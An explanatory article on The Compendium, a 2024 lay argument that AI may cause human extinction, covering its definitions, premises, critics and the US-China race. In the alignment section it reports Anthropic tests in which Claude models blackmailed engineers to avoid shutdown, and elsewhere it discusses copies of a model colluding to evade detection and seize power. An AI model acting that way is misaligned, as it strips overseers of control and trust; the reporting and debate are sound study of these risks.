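# The Compendium (2024): a case for AI extinction risk written for lay readers

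## What the Compendium is, who wrote it and why

*The Compendium* is a long online document about the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi published it on its own website at the end of October 2024. They wrote it for people with no knowledge of AI. It focuses on the race among a few companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. The document's thesis, stated on its front page, is that ideologically motivated companies are racing to build AI smarter than humans, large technology firms back them, states are joining in, and "no one knows how to keep control of these AIs."

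In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the chief executives of the three main AI companies signed it, according to *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that Miotti co-wrote. The statement gave no reasons for the concern. In announcing the Compendium, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues conceded that others had already made most of its points, but they thought no single document had joined those points into a "comprehensive worldview".

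The chapters follow the order of the argument. The introduction and the chapter on the state of AI today come first, the latter with figures on chips, electricity and training costs. In the chapter on intelligence, the authors consider whether any obstacles remain between present systems and AGI. They next describe the catastrophe they expect, then explain in the chapter on AI safety why they think nobody is close to preventing it by technical means. They criticise existing policy in the chapter on governance, and in another chapter they sort the people driving the race into five groups by motive. They end with things an ordinary reader can do.

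### The authors and their organisations

Leahy was chief executive of Conjecture, Alfour was a co-founder and Scammell was chief operating officer. Shimi had been one of the company's early employees. Miotti had founded ControlAI and was its executive director.

Conjecture is a for-profit company in London that Leahy, Alfour and Sid Black founded in 2022 to do research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most of its first staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built large language models and released them openly. ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing AI far more capable than humanity. It drafts bills for the UK and the US, makes videos and seeks politicians' support.

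The two organisations have since become more closely linked. Leahy became the US director of ControlAI, which has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional staff since mid-2025. Some of the people behind the Compendium build AI systems for a living, some lobby against the most powerful ones, and some do both.

### Why they wrote it

Leahy explained the project in a podcast interview, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, released on 22 November 2024 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He said that the idea was his, that he "roped everyone else in", and that he probably did not write the largest share. He gave three reasons for the project.

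The Compendium was written partly because the arguments for AI extinction risk were scattered across blog posts and interviews, often in odd places, so nobody could hand a newcomer the whole case at once. The people who wrote these arguments down also wrote for each other, relying on jargon and sometimes asking readers to accept a whole philosophy that the case for worrying about AI does not require.

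Evidence from outside the Compendium's team supports both complaints, though Leahy was a little too harsh on earlier writers. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo had set out an orderly case in one connected text, *AGI Safety from First Principles*, but he wrote it mainly for readers who knew machine learning. Three years later David Chalmers, a philosopher with a long interest in AI, was still asking publicly for a canonical statement of the argument, preferably one with premises and a conclusion. If he could not point to one, a newcomer was unlikely to find one.

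Readers on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate happens, had the same problem. In the thread *James Oofou's Shortform*, someone asked for a "one stop shop" article after finding the forum's well-known essays too scattered and exploratory. The obvious candidate was *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for the danger longer than almost anyone. The complaint in the thread was that it persuades only people who already agree with Yudkowsky on nearly everything. For instance, he assumes that an AGI would be almost omnipotent.

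AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, fills the gap differently. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents each argument separately, breaks it into premises and lists selected counterarguments below it. One argument is that AI might speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and make them available to more people, which doesn't require AI to escape control. A reader can reject the other nine and still accept this one. Leahy and his co-authors instead tell one story in which each part depends on the part before, which makes their case easier for a beginner to follow but harder to accept only in part.

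Leahy's remaining reason was political. He said many people who speak about AI risk have conflicts of interest that keep them from describing the politics of the field candidly. For example, he says safety advocates in Washington often tell a policymaker that AI could kill everybody, then say no when the policymaker asks whether to ban it. Leahy attributes this to two camps within the "AI safety movement" that have not noticed they disagree. One camp wants nobody to build AGI, while the other thinks it acceptable, or even the best plan, for the right people to build it first. He put Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in the second camp, along with much of the network around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research, and effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources. He wanted the Compendium to "drive a wedge" between the camps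 so that they would argue in the open.

He also said he was free to do this because his money did not depend on anyone. That needs some qualification, because the company's launch announcement, *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup*, lists venture investors including Nat Friedman, the Collison brothers, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which Leahy named in the same interview as formerly part of the network he was attacking. FTX had collapsed two years before the Compendium appeared, so the old investment hardly gave anyone influence over him, but he was still criticising a network that had helped to fund his company. ControlAI has a stake too, because it campaigns for prohibition and the Compendium concludes in favour of it.

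### What the main terms mean

The argument climbs a ladder of three terms, and much depends on keeping the rungs apart.

The Compendium's summary defines AGI in two ways. Leahy and colleagues first introduce it as an artificial intelligence that exceeds that of humans. Three paragraphs later, they write that once AI can do all the tasks a human can do on a computer, "it will functionally be AGI". Their argument relies on the second definition, which only requires AI to match humans. Its central claim is that an AI able to do everything people do at a computer can do AI research, which is also done at a computer, and could then improve its successors. That process is supposed to lead to greater-than-human ability, so including such ability in the definition of AGI would assume part of what Leahy and colleagues have to show.

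The computer-task definition is also easier to test, since one can list tasks and check them off. Leahy used it in the interview, describing AGI as "a system that can do everything a human could at a computer." But this doesn't specify which human. A typical office worker cannot do AI research, so an AI that matched only the typical worker would not set off the chain of improvement. Leahy's own comparisons were with senior engineers, senior managers and chief executives, which suggests he had skilled people in mind, and the argument requires that reading. The definition is also stricter than the argument requires in one respect, because an AI that excelled at AI research but could not run a company would fall short of AGI, yet could start the same chain of improvement.

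Leahy defines **superintelligence** as a system smarter than all of humanity. He expects it within about six months of the first AGI, perhaps sooner, because a company could copy the system onto vast numbers of chips and run it far faster than any person thinks. Whatever one copy learned could be shared with the rest immediately. ControlAI, on its page *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, describes superintelligent AI as more capable than any person, company or nation at everything humans do. Leahy's definition is stricter, because an AI could outdo every individual country but not all of them working together.

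**Godlike AI** is the highest level of AI, so far beyond humanity that people could neither resist nor steer it. *Taking control*, an earlier paper, credits the phrase to Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023. It uses the phrase as a more vivid name for any AI that surpasses human performance, including AGI and superintelligence. In the Compendium, the phrase refers to a separate, later stage. This change makes the argument clearer, because a reader may well agree that a godlike AI would be fatal but doubt that building AGI would lead to one.

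**Alignment** means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the values that its makers or users intend. The Compendium adopts a similar, standard definition but applies the word much more widely, to include how whole cultures and countries could reconcile what they want and how anyone could foresee the consequences of acting on it. When The Compendium calls alignment one of the hardest problems people have faced, it means the problem of getting a godlike AI to serve humanity when people disagree about what they want. That is much harder than getting a chatbot to follow instructions, an engineering problem on which companies are making visible progress.

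### The argument in outline

The Compendium presents its case as a narrative, without numbered premises. The argument in the summary by Leahy and colleagues has eight steps. (1) AI improves mainly because companies spend more on computing power and data, and progress does not have to wait for new scientific ideas. (2) Nobody has a formal theory of intelligence that could show where this will stop, so the sensible guide is the record so far, which shows rapid gains. (3) If the gains continue, AI will be able to do every task a human can do at a computer, which is AGI. (4) AGI can do AI research, so it will quickly lead to superintelligence and then to godlike AI. (5) Such systems would reshape the world without regard for people, who would be powerless to stop them, much as humans have wiped out other species without hating them. (6) Preventing this means solving alignment, which would take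 Nobel-level breakthroughs, billions or trillions of dollars and probably more time than is left. (7) Technical safety work is not on course to succeed and present governance cannot halt the race to AGI, in part because the companies in the race have captured much of both. (8) Humanity must therefore oppose the race and build global institutions strong enough to control the technology.

The first five steps are about what AI will become and do, the next two are about human abilities and institutions, and the last is a recommendation. An objection to one kind of step may not affect the others. Someone who expects progress to stall would reject step 3, while someone who expects companies to solve alignment along the way would accept step 3 and reject step 6. The Compendium also makes some claims more confidently than others. Step 4 states flatly that AGI "will quickly scale to superintelligence",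 but the authors only "suspect" that there is not enough time to solve alignment.

Step 8 gives little detail on what the institutions would do. *A Narrow Path*, a companion document that Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) announced on 7 October 2024, covers this. It takes as given the extinction risk that the Compendium argues is real, and proposes a plan for policymakers in three phases: national laws and institutions to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, an international system to make that ban hold, and then a science of intelligence that people could use to build powerful AI they control.

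### Later versions

The authors called the Compendium a "living document" and promised to keep revising it as they learned more. There is also a PDF edition. The notes to a podcast episode with Leahy and Alfour, also called *The Compendium*, link to it but wrongly date the document to 2023.

Readers soon pointed out things to revise. The chapter on the state of AI named electricity as the most likely constraint on progress, and said that data centres training modern AI use up to as much electricity as 1,000 average American households use in a year. One reader calculated that a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips then standard for training, draws about 150 megawatts, as much as some 121,000 households. The Compendium's figure was about right only for the energy used in one training run of a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It understated the power a grid has to supply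 by a factor of about a hundred, which made electricity look like a much weaker constraint than it was.

Another error exaggerated how fast training costs were falling. In a footnote, The Compendium compared the estimated $43,000 cost of training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in 2019 with a cost of $20 in 2024. But the $43,000 was for the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the $20 was for a version less than a tenth of the size. Training the full model in 2024 cost about $250, so the cost had fallen by a factor of roughly 170, not the more than 2,000 that the footnote implied. A drop that steep in five years still supports the point that training costs were falling fast.

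They accepted the correction about GPT-2, promised to check the electricity figures, and said they would reread the evidence behind a passage on deceptive behaviour by o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. They described these as changes for the next minor update.

The authors planned a second version with larger projects for readers who already knew the field and wanted to do more than talk to friends and post online. At the last minute, they cut a closing section from the first version on how civic action, communication and coordination would together prevent extinction, because they could not get the point across well enough before their deadline.

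## The argument from today's AI to human extinction

The Compendium's forecast rests on five premises: AI improves mainly through spending, this improvement will bring it to human level, human-level AI will soon far surpass humans, people will be powerless against it, and nobody will have solved alignment by then. Each premise builds on the one before, so modest doubts add up. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones, would give the conclusion about a 33% chance. According to *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a reply to Chalmers's request for premises and a conclusion, most people who expect disaster came to that view by updating on many separate pieces of evidence rather than by a chain of deduction. The Compendium does present its case as a chain, though, so its conclusion depends on every premise.

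### Progress through spending

Leahy and colleagues call the current way of building AI a "brute-force paradigm" in which developers run short of resources before they run short of insights. A developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of parameters, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a huge amount of data. More chips and more data usually give a more capable network.

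Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives examples that support this in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. One of the past decade's biggest advances amounted to replacing f(x) with f(x) + x, so that each layer of a network adds to its input instead of overwriting it. Another came from fixing a bug that had skewed earlier estimates of how to scale models up. These were simple insights of a kind that a large and well-funded staff will keep finding.

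Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google disagrees. In Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, he says that making today's networks larger doesn't solve every problem, and gives long-term memory as an example. Some researchers had hoped to achieve it by lengthening the context window, the text a model can consider at once, but he thinks the window is more like short-term memory.

Leahy partly agrees about the value of insight. He told the Future of Life Institute he was fairly sure that undiscovered algorithms exist that are ten to a million times more efficient than current methods, and that human-level AI might in principle run on a laptop. But he doesn't expect anyone to need such algorithms to build the first AGI, because he thinks it will be clumsy and wasteful. He thinks a new insight could bring AGI sooner, but that the lack of one won't delay it for long.

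Leahy also says that AI is "grown, not written", and he uses the Oracle database to explain why this matters. The database has some 20 million lines of tangled code, and a small change can require days of testing. Ordinary software stops improving when it becomes too complex for its engineers to understand, but a neural network keeps gaining ability however little anyone understands it. Its makers can therefore end up with a very powerful system full of faults they cannot find.

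His interviewer, Gus Docker, pointed out that such faults had not stopped OpenAI from selling a useful chatbot. Leahy answered that the reliability a system needs depends on what it controls. He was happy to use Claude for work, but would not accept the same error rate in a superintelligence running governments and armies. His answer is reasonable, but it means ignorance about how AI works is deadly only if the later premises are true.

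### Where the trend leads

Leahy thinks general intelligence is made up of smaller tasks. A chief executive, for example, reasons about other people, makes decisions and writes things down, and by 2024 ChatGPT could do many of these tasks. When someone objects that AI lacks "agency" or "true planning", he asks what they would measure. Once they name something measurable, such as how long a system can work towards a goal, he says AI is improving at it.

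The Compendium admits that no science can say how far this trend will go. A real theory of intelligence would let researchers prove statements such as "driving a car takes at least this much intelligence", much as computer scientists have proved that sorting a list takes a minimum amount of work. The closest AI has to this is its scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's average error from its size, data and computing power, but not whether the model can drive. The Compendium concludes that people should go by the trend. But without a theory, nobody can rule out a plateau either, so forecasters should be less certain in both directions.

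Leahy used a hypothetical to show how a trend can mislead people. Suppose a quantity has taken a century to reach 3, and the goal is 100. At the average pace so far, the rest would take more than 3,000 years. But if the quantity doubles every two years, it grows to 6, 12, 24, 48 and then 96, and passes 100 just after year ten.

The arithmetic is right, and the conclusion changes little if the goal is further off than people think, since reaching 1,000 would take only about seven more years. It depends much more on the doubling time staying fixed. If each doubling took twice as long as the one before, reaching 96 would take 62 years. The example also assumes that one number can measure progress and that somebody knows which value counts as human level. Docker gave an example of this going wrong. At 18 he decided not to get a driving licence because self-driving cars seemed so close. Leahy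 replied that Waymo's cars already drove themselves around San Francisco, which is true, but they took years longer to arrive than Docker had expected.

The trend since then has mostly supported Leahy's view. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had declared that AGI is here. The test closest to Leahy's definition of AGI is probably OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the new model a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for an earlier model. That is fast progress, but the model still can't do everything a person can do at a computer.

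The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the single rising scale that the doubling example relies on. They expect AI to be superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others, and to make surprising errors even where it excels. So AGI in Leahy's sense will arrive only when the slowest skill catches up. This is only partly reassuring, because the next premise depends on just one of those skills, AI research.

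### From AGI to superintelligence

The Compendium expects an AI "about as smart as humanity" to pass every human scientific frontier within weeks or months. Leahy expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to take at most six months. He asked Docker whether he would feel good if OpenAI announced that it would release 80 billion virtual humans onto the internet the next week. Leahy thinks even one worker as bright as the mathematician John von Neumann would be the smartest thing on the planet if it never slept or got distracted. Situational Awareness similarly estimates that companies could run millions of automated AI researchers, soon at ten times human speed or more.

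LessWrong readers replied that the Compendium assumes this jump without arguing for it. One thought a sudden leap was possible but was very unsure. Doubt is reasonable because AI research depends on experiments as well as ideas, and a million copies would compete for the chips those experiments need. Nobody yet knows whether such bottlenecks would slow progress by weeks or by years.

Leahy's claim is at least specific enough to be proved wrong. If Brockman was right that AGI arrived in September 2026, superintelligence should follow by March 2027. Leahy could fairly answer that a model that still fails more than a quarter of a computer-use test is not AGI by his definition, so the six months have not started.

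The conclusion depends heavily on how fast AI advances from AGI to superintelligence to godlike AI. One reader agreed that a literally godlike AI would probably be catastrophic without a solution to a very hard version of alignment, but was more optimistic about superintelligence and even more so about AGI. This reader hoped that humanity would stop before reaching godlike AI. People would have time to do that if the advance took decades, but probably not if it took six months.

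### Why people would be powerless

The Compendium supports this premise with the principle that "powerful entities control weaker ones", and that the weak can fight back only where the strong are not really so strong. It draws an analogy to the Holocene extinction, the continuing loss of species since the end of the last ice age. Humans have driven this loss because they wanted the land or the food, and the animals could not stop them.

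The Compendium also uses chess, putting the odds of an average player, rated 1200 on the Elo scale, against a grandmaster rated 2500 at one in a million, and against the best chess program, rated 3600, at essentially zero. The first figure is wrong. The standard formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the gap in ratings and a draw counts as half a win. A gap of 1,300 points gives about 1 in 1,800. One in a million is the figure for a gap of 2,400, which is the gap between the average player and the program. The Compendium therefore exaggerates the grandmaster's advantage more than 500-fold, but it is right that the average player has essentially no chance against the program.

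A more serious problem is that chess gives both sides equal pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* considers a game with unequal pieces. AlphaZero has a rating of about 3500, and a pawn is worth roughly 200 rating points. A queen is usually counted as nine pawns, so without its queen AlphaZero would play at around 1700, and a grandmaster should beat it easily. In a conflict with AI, humanity would start with nearly all the pieces, including the power stations and the armies. That advantage shrinks as people give AI systems control of money, machines and weapons.

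One reader objected that chess is perfectly predictable while the real world is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors can ruin any forecast. *The Power of Intelligence* similarly questions the common assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. These limits are real, but they apply to people too, and an AI would only have to forecast better than its opponents. It wouldn't have to be better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows that a leading chess program still evaluates some positions worse than humans do, but its rating implies odds of about 100 to 1 against Magnus Carlsen at his peak.

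Some readers rejected the principle itself. One pointed out that small groups of civilians control armies that could overthrow them, and that most countries don't have constant coups. Governments manage this even though they can't read or edit generals' minds, while developers can do something like both to an AI. The reader also noted that a driver controls a much larger truck, and asked why a powerful AI should lack similar controls.

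Another reader answered that an army is not a single entity. A coup takes coordination, and in the United States subordinates would report a general who ordered one. A third reader raised the same problem for the Compendium, asking why a billion copies of a future model should find it any easier to plot together, avoid detection and hold on to power afterwards.

The best reply was that copies of one model share the same parameters and so probably have very similar values. A developer can retrain one copy and send the change to millions of others, which no army can do with its soldiers. This makes a conspiracy among copies of one model much more plausible than one among generals. This reasoning applies little to rival models from different companies, which might have reason to expose each other. Uniformity also helps the people in charge, because when they find a flaw in one copy, they know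 the others have it too.

The reader who doubted the conspiracy still expected AIs to end up with most of the world's wealth and power, but probably by lawful means. Humans might enhance their own minds to keep up, or keep a place through law and tradition. Other readers were not reassured. If AI workers become cheap enough, human labour loses its value, and people have nothing the AIs want except their land and other property. One reader compared this with the enclosures in England, when landowners fenced off common land that villagers had relied on. Trade would no longer protect people, so their survival would depend on whether the AIs cared about them.

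The analogy with animals raises the same question. A critic observed that humans have grown kinder to animals as they have grown more capable, setting up nature reserves and even trying to bring back the mammoth. This is true, although the change came after the mammoth had died out. The example suggests that the fate of the weak depends on what the strong value, and we can't predict what AI will value from the Holocene extinction alone.

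A single analogy is a weak basis for a forecast. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared several, including human intelligence, corporations and existing AI systems, and found that they supported estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070. Even the low end would justify some precautions. But MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, considers extinction much more likely than the high end, and expects it by default unless governments step in.

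### The missing step to extinction

The Compendium says that godlike AI could kill people without being hostile, because its goals will diverge from theirs and it will have the power to pursue its own. One reader objected to the wording, calling this a distinction without a difference, since bank robbers want money rather than deaths and nobody calls them harmless. Others asked why the goals would diverge so far. They said that existing chatbots understand human values rather well and usually act on them, and asked why a small difference in values would become lethal as AI grows more powerful.

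The chapter on catastrophe ends by raising this question and leaves the answer to the chapter on AI safety. One reader found good reasons there to think alignment is hard, but no clear account of why an imperfectly aligned AI would be indifferent to human life. Another found no detailed argument for extinction anywhere in The Compendium beyond the comparison with a smarter species. The authors conceded that several people had told them this part needed more detail and said they were working on it. They added that the complaint came much more from very technical readers than from the non-technical readers they were writing for.

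Leahy was vaguer about extinction than about loss of control. He told Docker that once an uncontrolled superintelligence exists, humans no longer affect the future, and "whether we die immediately or we hang around for a little bit" hardly matters. He compared people to chimps in a zoo whose keeper will probably stop feeding them. Public debate is also vague about extinction. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. The Compendium makes a decent case that people could lose control of a godlike AI. To conclude that everyone would then die, it needs something like the argument about land and resources, which its readers explained more clearly than it did.

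### Whether alignment can come in time

The Compendium's case for pessimism starts with values. People struggle to say what they want, and whole cultures disagree about questions such as immigration or the role of the state. The Compendium warns that if nobody reconciles these values, AI systems will "ardently defend a shadow of what we actually care about". Someone must also predict the effects of acting on those values, which would take better science in every technical field. The Compendium doubts that AI can take over this work, because humans would have to check it. It compares this to preschoolers reviewing "the work of a million Einsteins".

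One reader responded to the worry about values by proposing constitutions, written principles that an AI has to follow. Human constitutions set out how to settle moral disputes and amend the rules without settling every dispute themselves, and an AI's constitution could do the same. This makes the problem smaller, but developers would still have to make the AI follow the document in situations nobody had foreseen. The reader also suggested asking the AI what it knows about a plan's consequences, which works only if it answers honestly.

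Another reader rejected the comparison to preschoolers. If AI improves gradually, this reader argued, overseeing it will be more like smart scientists reviewing the work of somewhat smarter ones, who must show all their working and pass tests in extreme situations. That task is much more manageable, but the argument depends on gradual progress, which the Compendium denies.

Leahy accepts that alignment could work step by step if developers stopped after each new model until they understood every neuron in it. He says companies instead take the largest step they think they can get away with, like chemists mixing explosives as fast as possible. He also distrusts training by reward, giving the example of a dog that has learned what gets it food and so begs one owner for a second breakfast after the other has already fed it.

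The Compendium also argues that such training is "whack-a-mole" because it teaches a system to stop showing bad behaviour without removing the cause. When one reader doubted this, another cited three 2024 papers which found that chatbots' safety training carried over poorly when the models acted as agents with tools. The models would refuse to explain how to do something harmful and then do it.

Newer evidence is more encouraging. In 2025 Anthropic tested its models in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, but that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done it in the same evaluation. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company blamed the behaviour mainly on internet text that portrays AI as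 evil. One of the Compendium's readers had much the same worry in 2024, that a model that has learned to imitate many characters might slip into playing a villain.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) cut the misbehaviour to about zero by training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This training was quite different from the test, in which the AI itself faces the dilemma. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but not the results on separate audits. So the Compendium was right about training on cases like the test, but too quick to dismiss other kinds. Even this success is a long way from what the Compendium demands, because a superintelligence would face situations unlike anything in its training.

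AI has also begun to do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the task of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, a small-scale version of humans supervising something smarter than themselves. The agents outperformed human researchers. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that automated researchers could significantly reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, while largely preserving the model's abilities. But Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that the tests only approximate real misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

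Both projects chose problems with measurable results, where humans can check the work fairly easily. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith expects people to evaluate this experimental research reasonably well because it looks like normal science. He is less confident about conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it, though he expects automated experiments to help there too. A commenter on Carlsmith's piece argued that companies can measure progress in AI's abilities by their revenue and try again after a failure, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement and may not allow a second attempt.

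## The race to build AGI and what the authors want done

Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that money alone cannot explain the race to AGI. He said that before the recent boom, a hard-nosed Wall Street analyst would have found the investment made no sense. The Compendium therefore sorts the people in the race into five overlapping groups by motive.

Utopists believe AGI will bring a wonderful future if the right people, meaning themselves, build it. Leahy counts Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and many effective altruists among them. Big Tech firms such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon want power, whether or not they believe in utopia. Accelerationists, mostly libertarians, think technology is good in itself and that anyone who obstructs it does harm. Zealots want AI to replace humanity. Leahy puts Larry Page, a co-founder of Google,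 in this small group because Page accused Elon Musk of prejudice in favour of his own species when Musk objected to AI wiping people out. Opportunists are in it for the money, and Leahy says they were previously in blockchain.

The Compendium argues that ideology started the race and Big Tech now funds it. DeepMind and OpenAI began as small companies run by believers in AGI, and then Google, Microsoft and Amazon put their resources behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Leahy still thinks the utopists are the biggest problem, because the promise of a perfect future can be used to justify almost anything. He considers Big Tech more ruthless but more predictable, so he would see it as a less dangerous owner of AI if AGI were a long way off.

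Some of the companies' other critics tell a similar story. Torres's *TESCREAL* summarises a 2024 paper, written with Timnit Gebru, that traces the race to a family of movements from transhumanism to effective altruism. The Buddhism and AI Initiative's *Timeline of the AGI Movement* says that even people who disagree about today's AI agree on this history, but it adds no independent evidence because it takes the history partly from the Compendium and partly from Gebru and Torres.

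The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* puts more weight on how talk of AGI helps the companies, by making the technology look inevitable and giving governments an excuse to do nothing. The timing supports Leahy's account of how the race began, since Sam Altman was writing about superhuman AI as a threat to humanity in 2015, years before OpenAI had anything to sell. But the word "utopist" leaves out fear. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all worried about who else might build AGI first, and they could have worried about that without expecting AGI to bring utopia.

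Leahy explains how the race to build AGI sustains itself. Anyone worried enough to refuse to build AGI leaves the company or never joins, so the people who remain are the least worried. He gives their reassurances as little weight as an oil executive's opinion on climate change. This is a good reason not to treat insiders' confidence as evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Is racing China a prisoner's dilemma?

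The newest part of the race in 2024 was the entente strategy, a plan for the United States and its allies to reach powerful AI before China. In Amodei's version, democracies would secure the supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep the best chips from their adversaries. They would then use AI for military superiority and offer its benefits to countries that joined them. Leahy describes this as utopists frightening the US government into paying for the AGI they already wanted to build.

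Leahy's main objection is that nobody can win the race. He says it is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. He argues that "If China races to AGI, we die," and that if America races too, everyone dies slightly sooner.

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how far this holds. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to us, a rival controlling AGI is worth 20, controlling it ourselves is worth 100, and a world where nobody races is worth 80. The rival assigns the same values from its own side. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Whoever finishes first has a probability p of controlling the AGI it builds. Racing alone is then worth 100p to us, letting the rival race alone is worth 20p, and a race between both is worth 60p.

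| Who races | No chance of control | 10% chance of control | 90% chance of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Only us | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Only the rival | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Both | 0 | 6 | 54 |

If nobody can control AGI, Leahy is right, because joining a race gains nothing and starting one gives up a payoff of 80. With a 10% chance of control, racing becomes the best reply to a rival who is already racing, with a payoff of 6 instead of 2. Holding back is still much better if the rival holds back, with a payoff of 80 instead of 10. Both sides would hold back if each could be sure the other would, so the problem is trust and inspection. With these figures, the situation becomes a true prisoner's dilemma only when the chance of control exceeds 80%.

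So Leahy is right about the name across a wider range of cases than his argument needs, but wrong to say that racing could never help unless control is impossible. The calculation also leaves out a point in his favour: a close race probably makes control less likely. If a rival racing alone had a 30% chance of control, and a race between both cut this to 5%, holding back would be worth 6 and racing only 3.

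People who favour racing accept that close races are dangerous, and they argue that this is a reason to build a long lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says that a country two years ahead could pause for six months at a critical moment to make its systems safe, while one two months ahead could not pause at all. He thinks a treaty would be unstable, because each side would fear that the other was about to break it and race ahead, and a lead of a few months might be decisive. He also fears that a dictator with robotic police and soldiers could never be overthrown. Someone who shares that fear would value a rival's control at less than 20, and racing would then look better.

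Leahy complained that Aschenbrenner never justifies racing and simply trusts that people will muddle through on alignment. That is a little unfair, since the lead gained by racing is meant to give time for alignment work. But Aschenbrenner's case depends on a six-month lead being enough, and he doesn't show that it would be.

Others make the argument in less dramatic terms. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, urged the United States to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) proposes tighter chip controls to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies into releasing models without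 proper safety measures and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks safety talks with China would go better from a position of strength.

But in November 2026 Amodei estimated that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, which so short a lead would not allow. He would pause AI research and development, try very hard to reach a deal with China, and resume only if the deal failed, as slowly as he could without losing the race. His plan fits the middle column of the table better than it fits either Leahy's position or a dash for the lead.

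Leahy himself compares AGI to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Critics warned that the Soviet Union might strike before the shield was finished, and Carl Sagan's work on nuclear winter suggested that even a one-sided nuclear war would ruin the winner. The warning about a pre-emptive strike applies well to AGI. The nuclear winter argument applies less well, because Sagan could calculate the effects of smoke on sunlight, while the claim that AGI would kill its makers depends on the disputed chain of premises about alignment and power.

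In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, written with Amadori, Behrens and others, Alfour and Miotti have since described the other side more calmly. They call its view the "dominance doctrine", the prediction that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. People can test and dispute that prediction, but Leahy's talk of lying and gaslighting makes this harder.

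### The case against the companies

Leahy and colleagues say that the companies racing to build AGI have "co-opted" many AI safety efforts, undermined regulation and cut corners. Leahy compares them to tobacco firms, which spread doubt about the link between smoking and cancer and stalled by asking for more studies and committees. He thinks that AI companies want voluntary commitments and technical standards of their own making, and that every further round of evaluation gives them more time.

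Leahy gets his best-known example partly wrong. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning about humanity's survival and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Leahy says Altman replied that this was exactly what he had meant. Altman did respond evasively by talking about jobs, but he never said they were what he had meant, and later in the hearing he said he feared the industry could do significant harm to the world.

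The companies' own proposals are better evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a regulatory framework that OpenAI published. OpenAI described how the framework would override state laws in much more detail than how risks would be measured, what the danger thresholds would be or who would do the assessments. Policymakers would have to build most of what would make the system work. This fits Leahy's suspicion, though a company might also leave those parts open because nobody yet knows how to write them.

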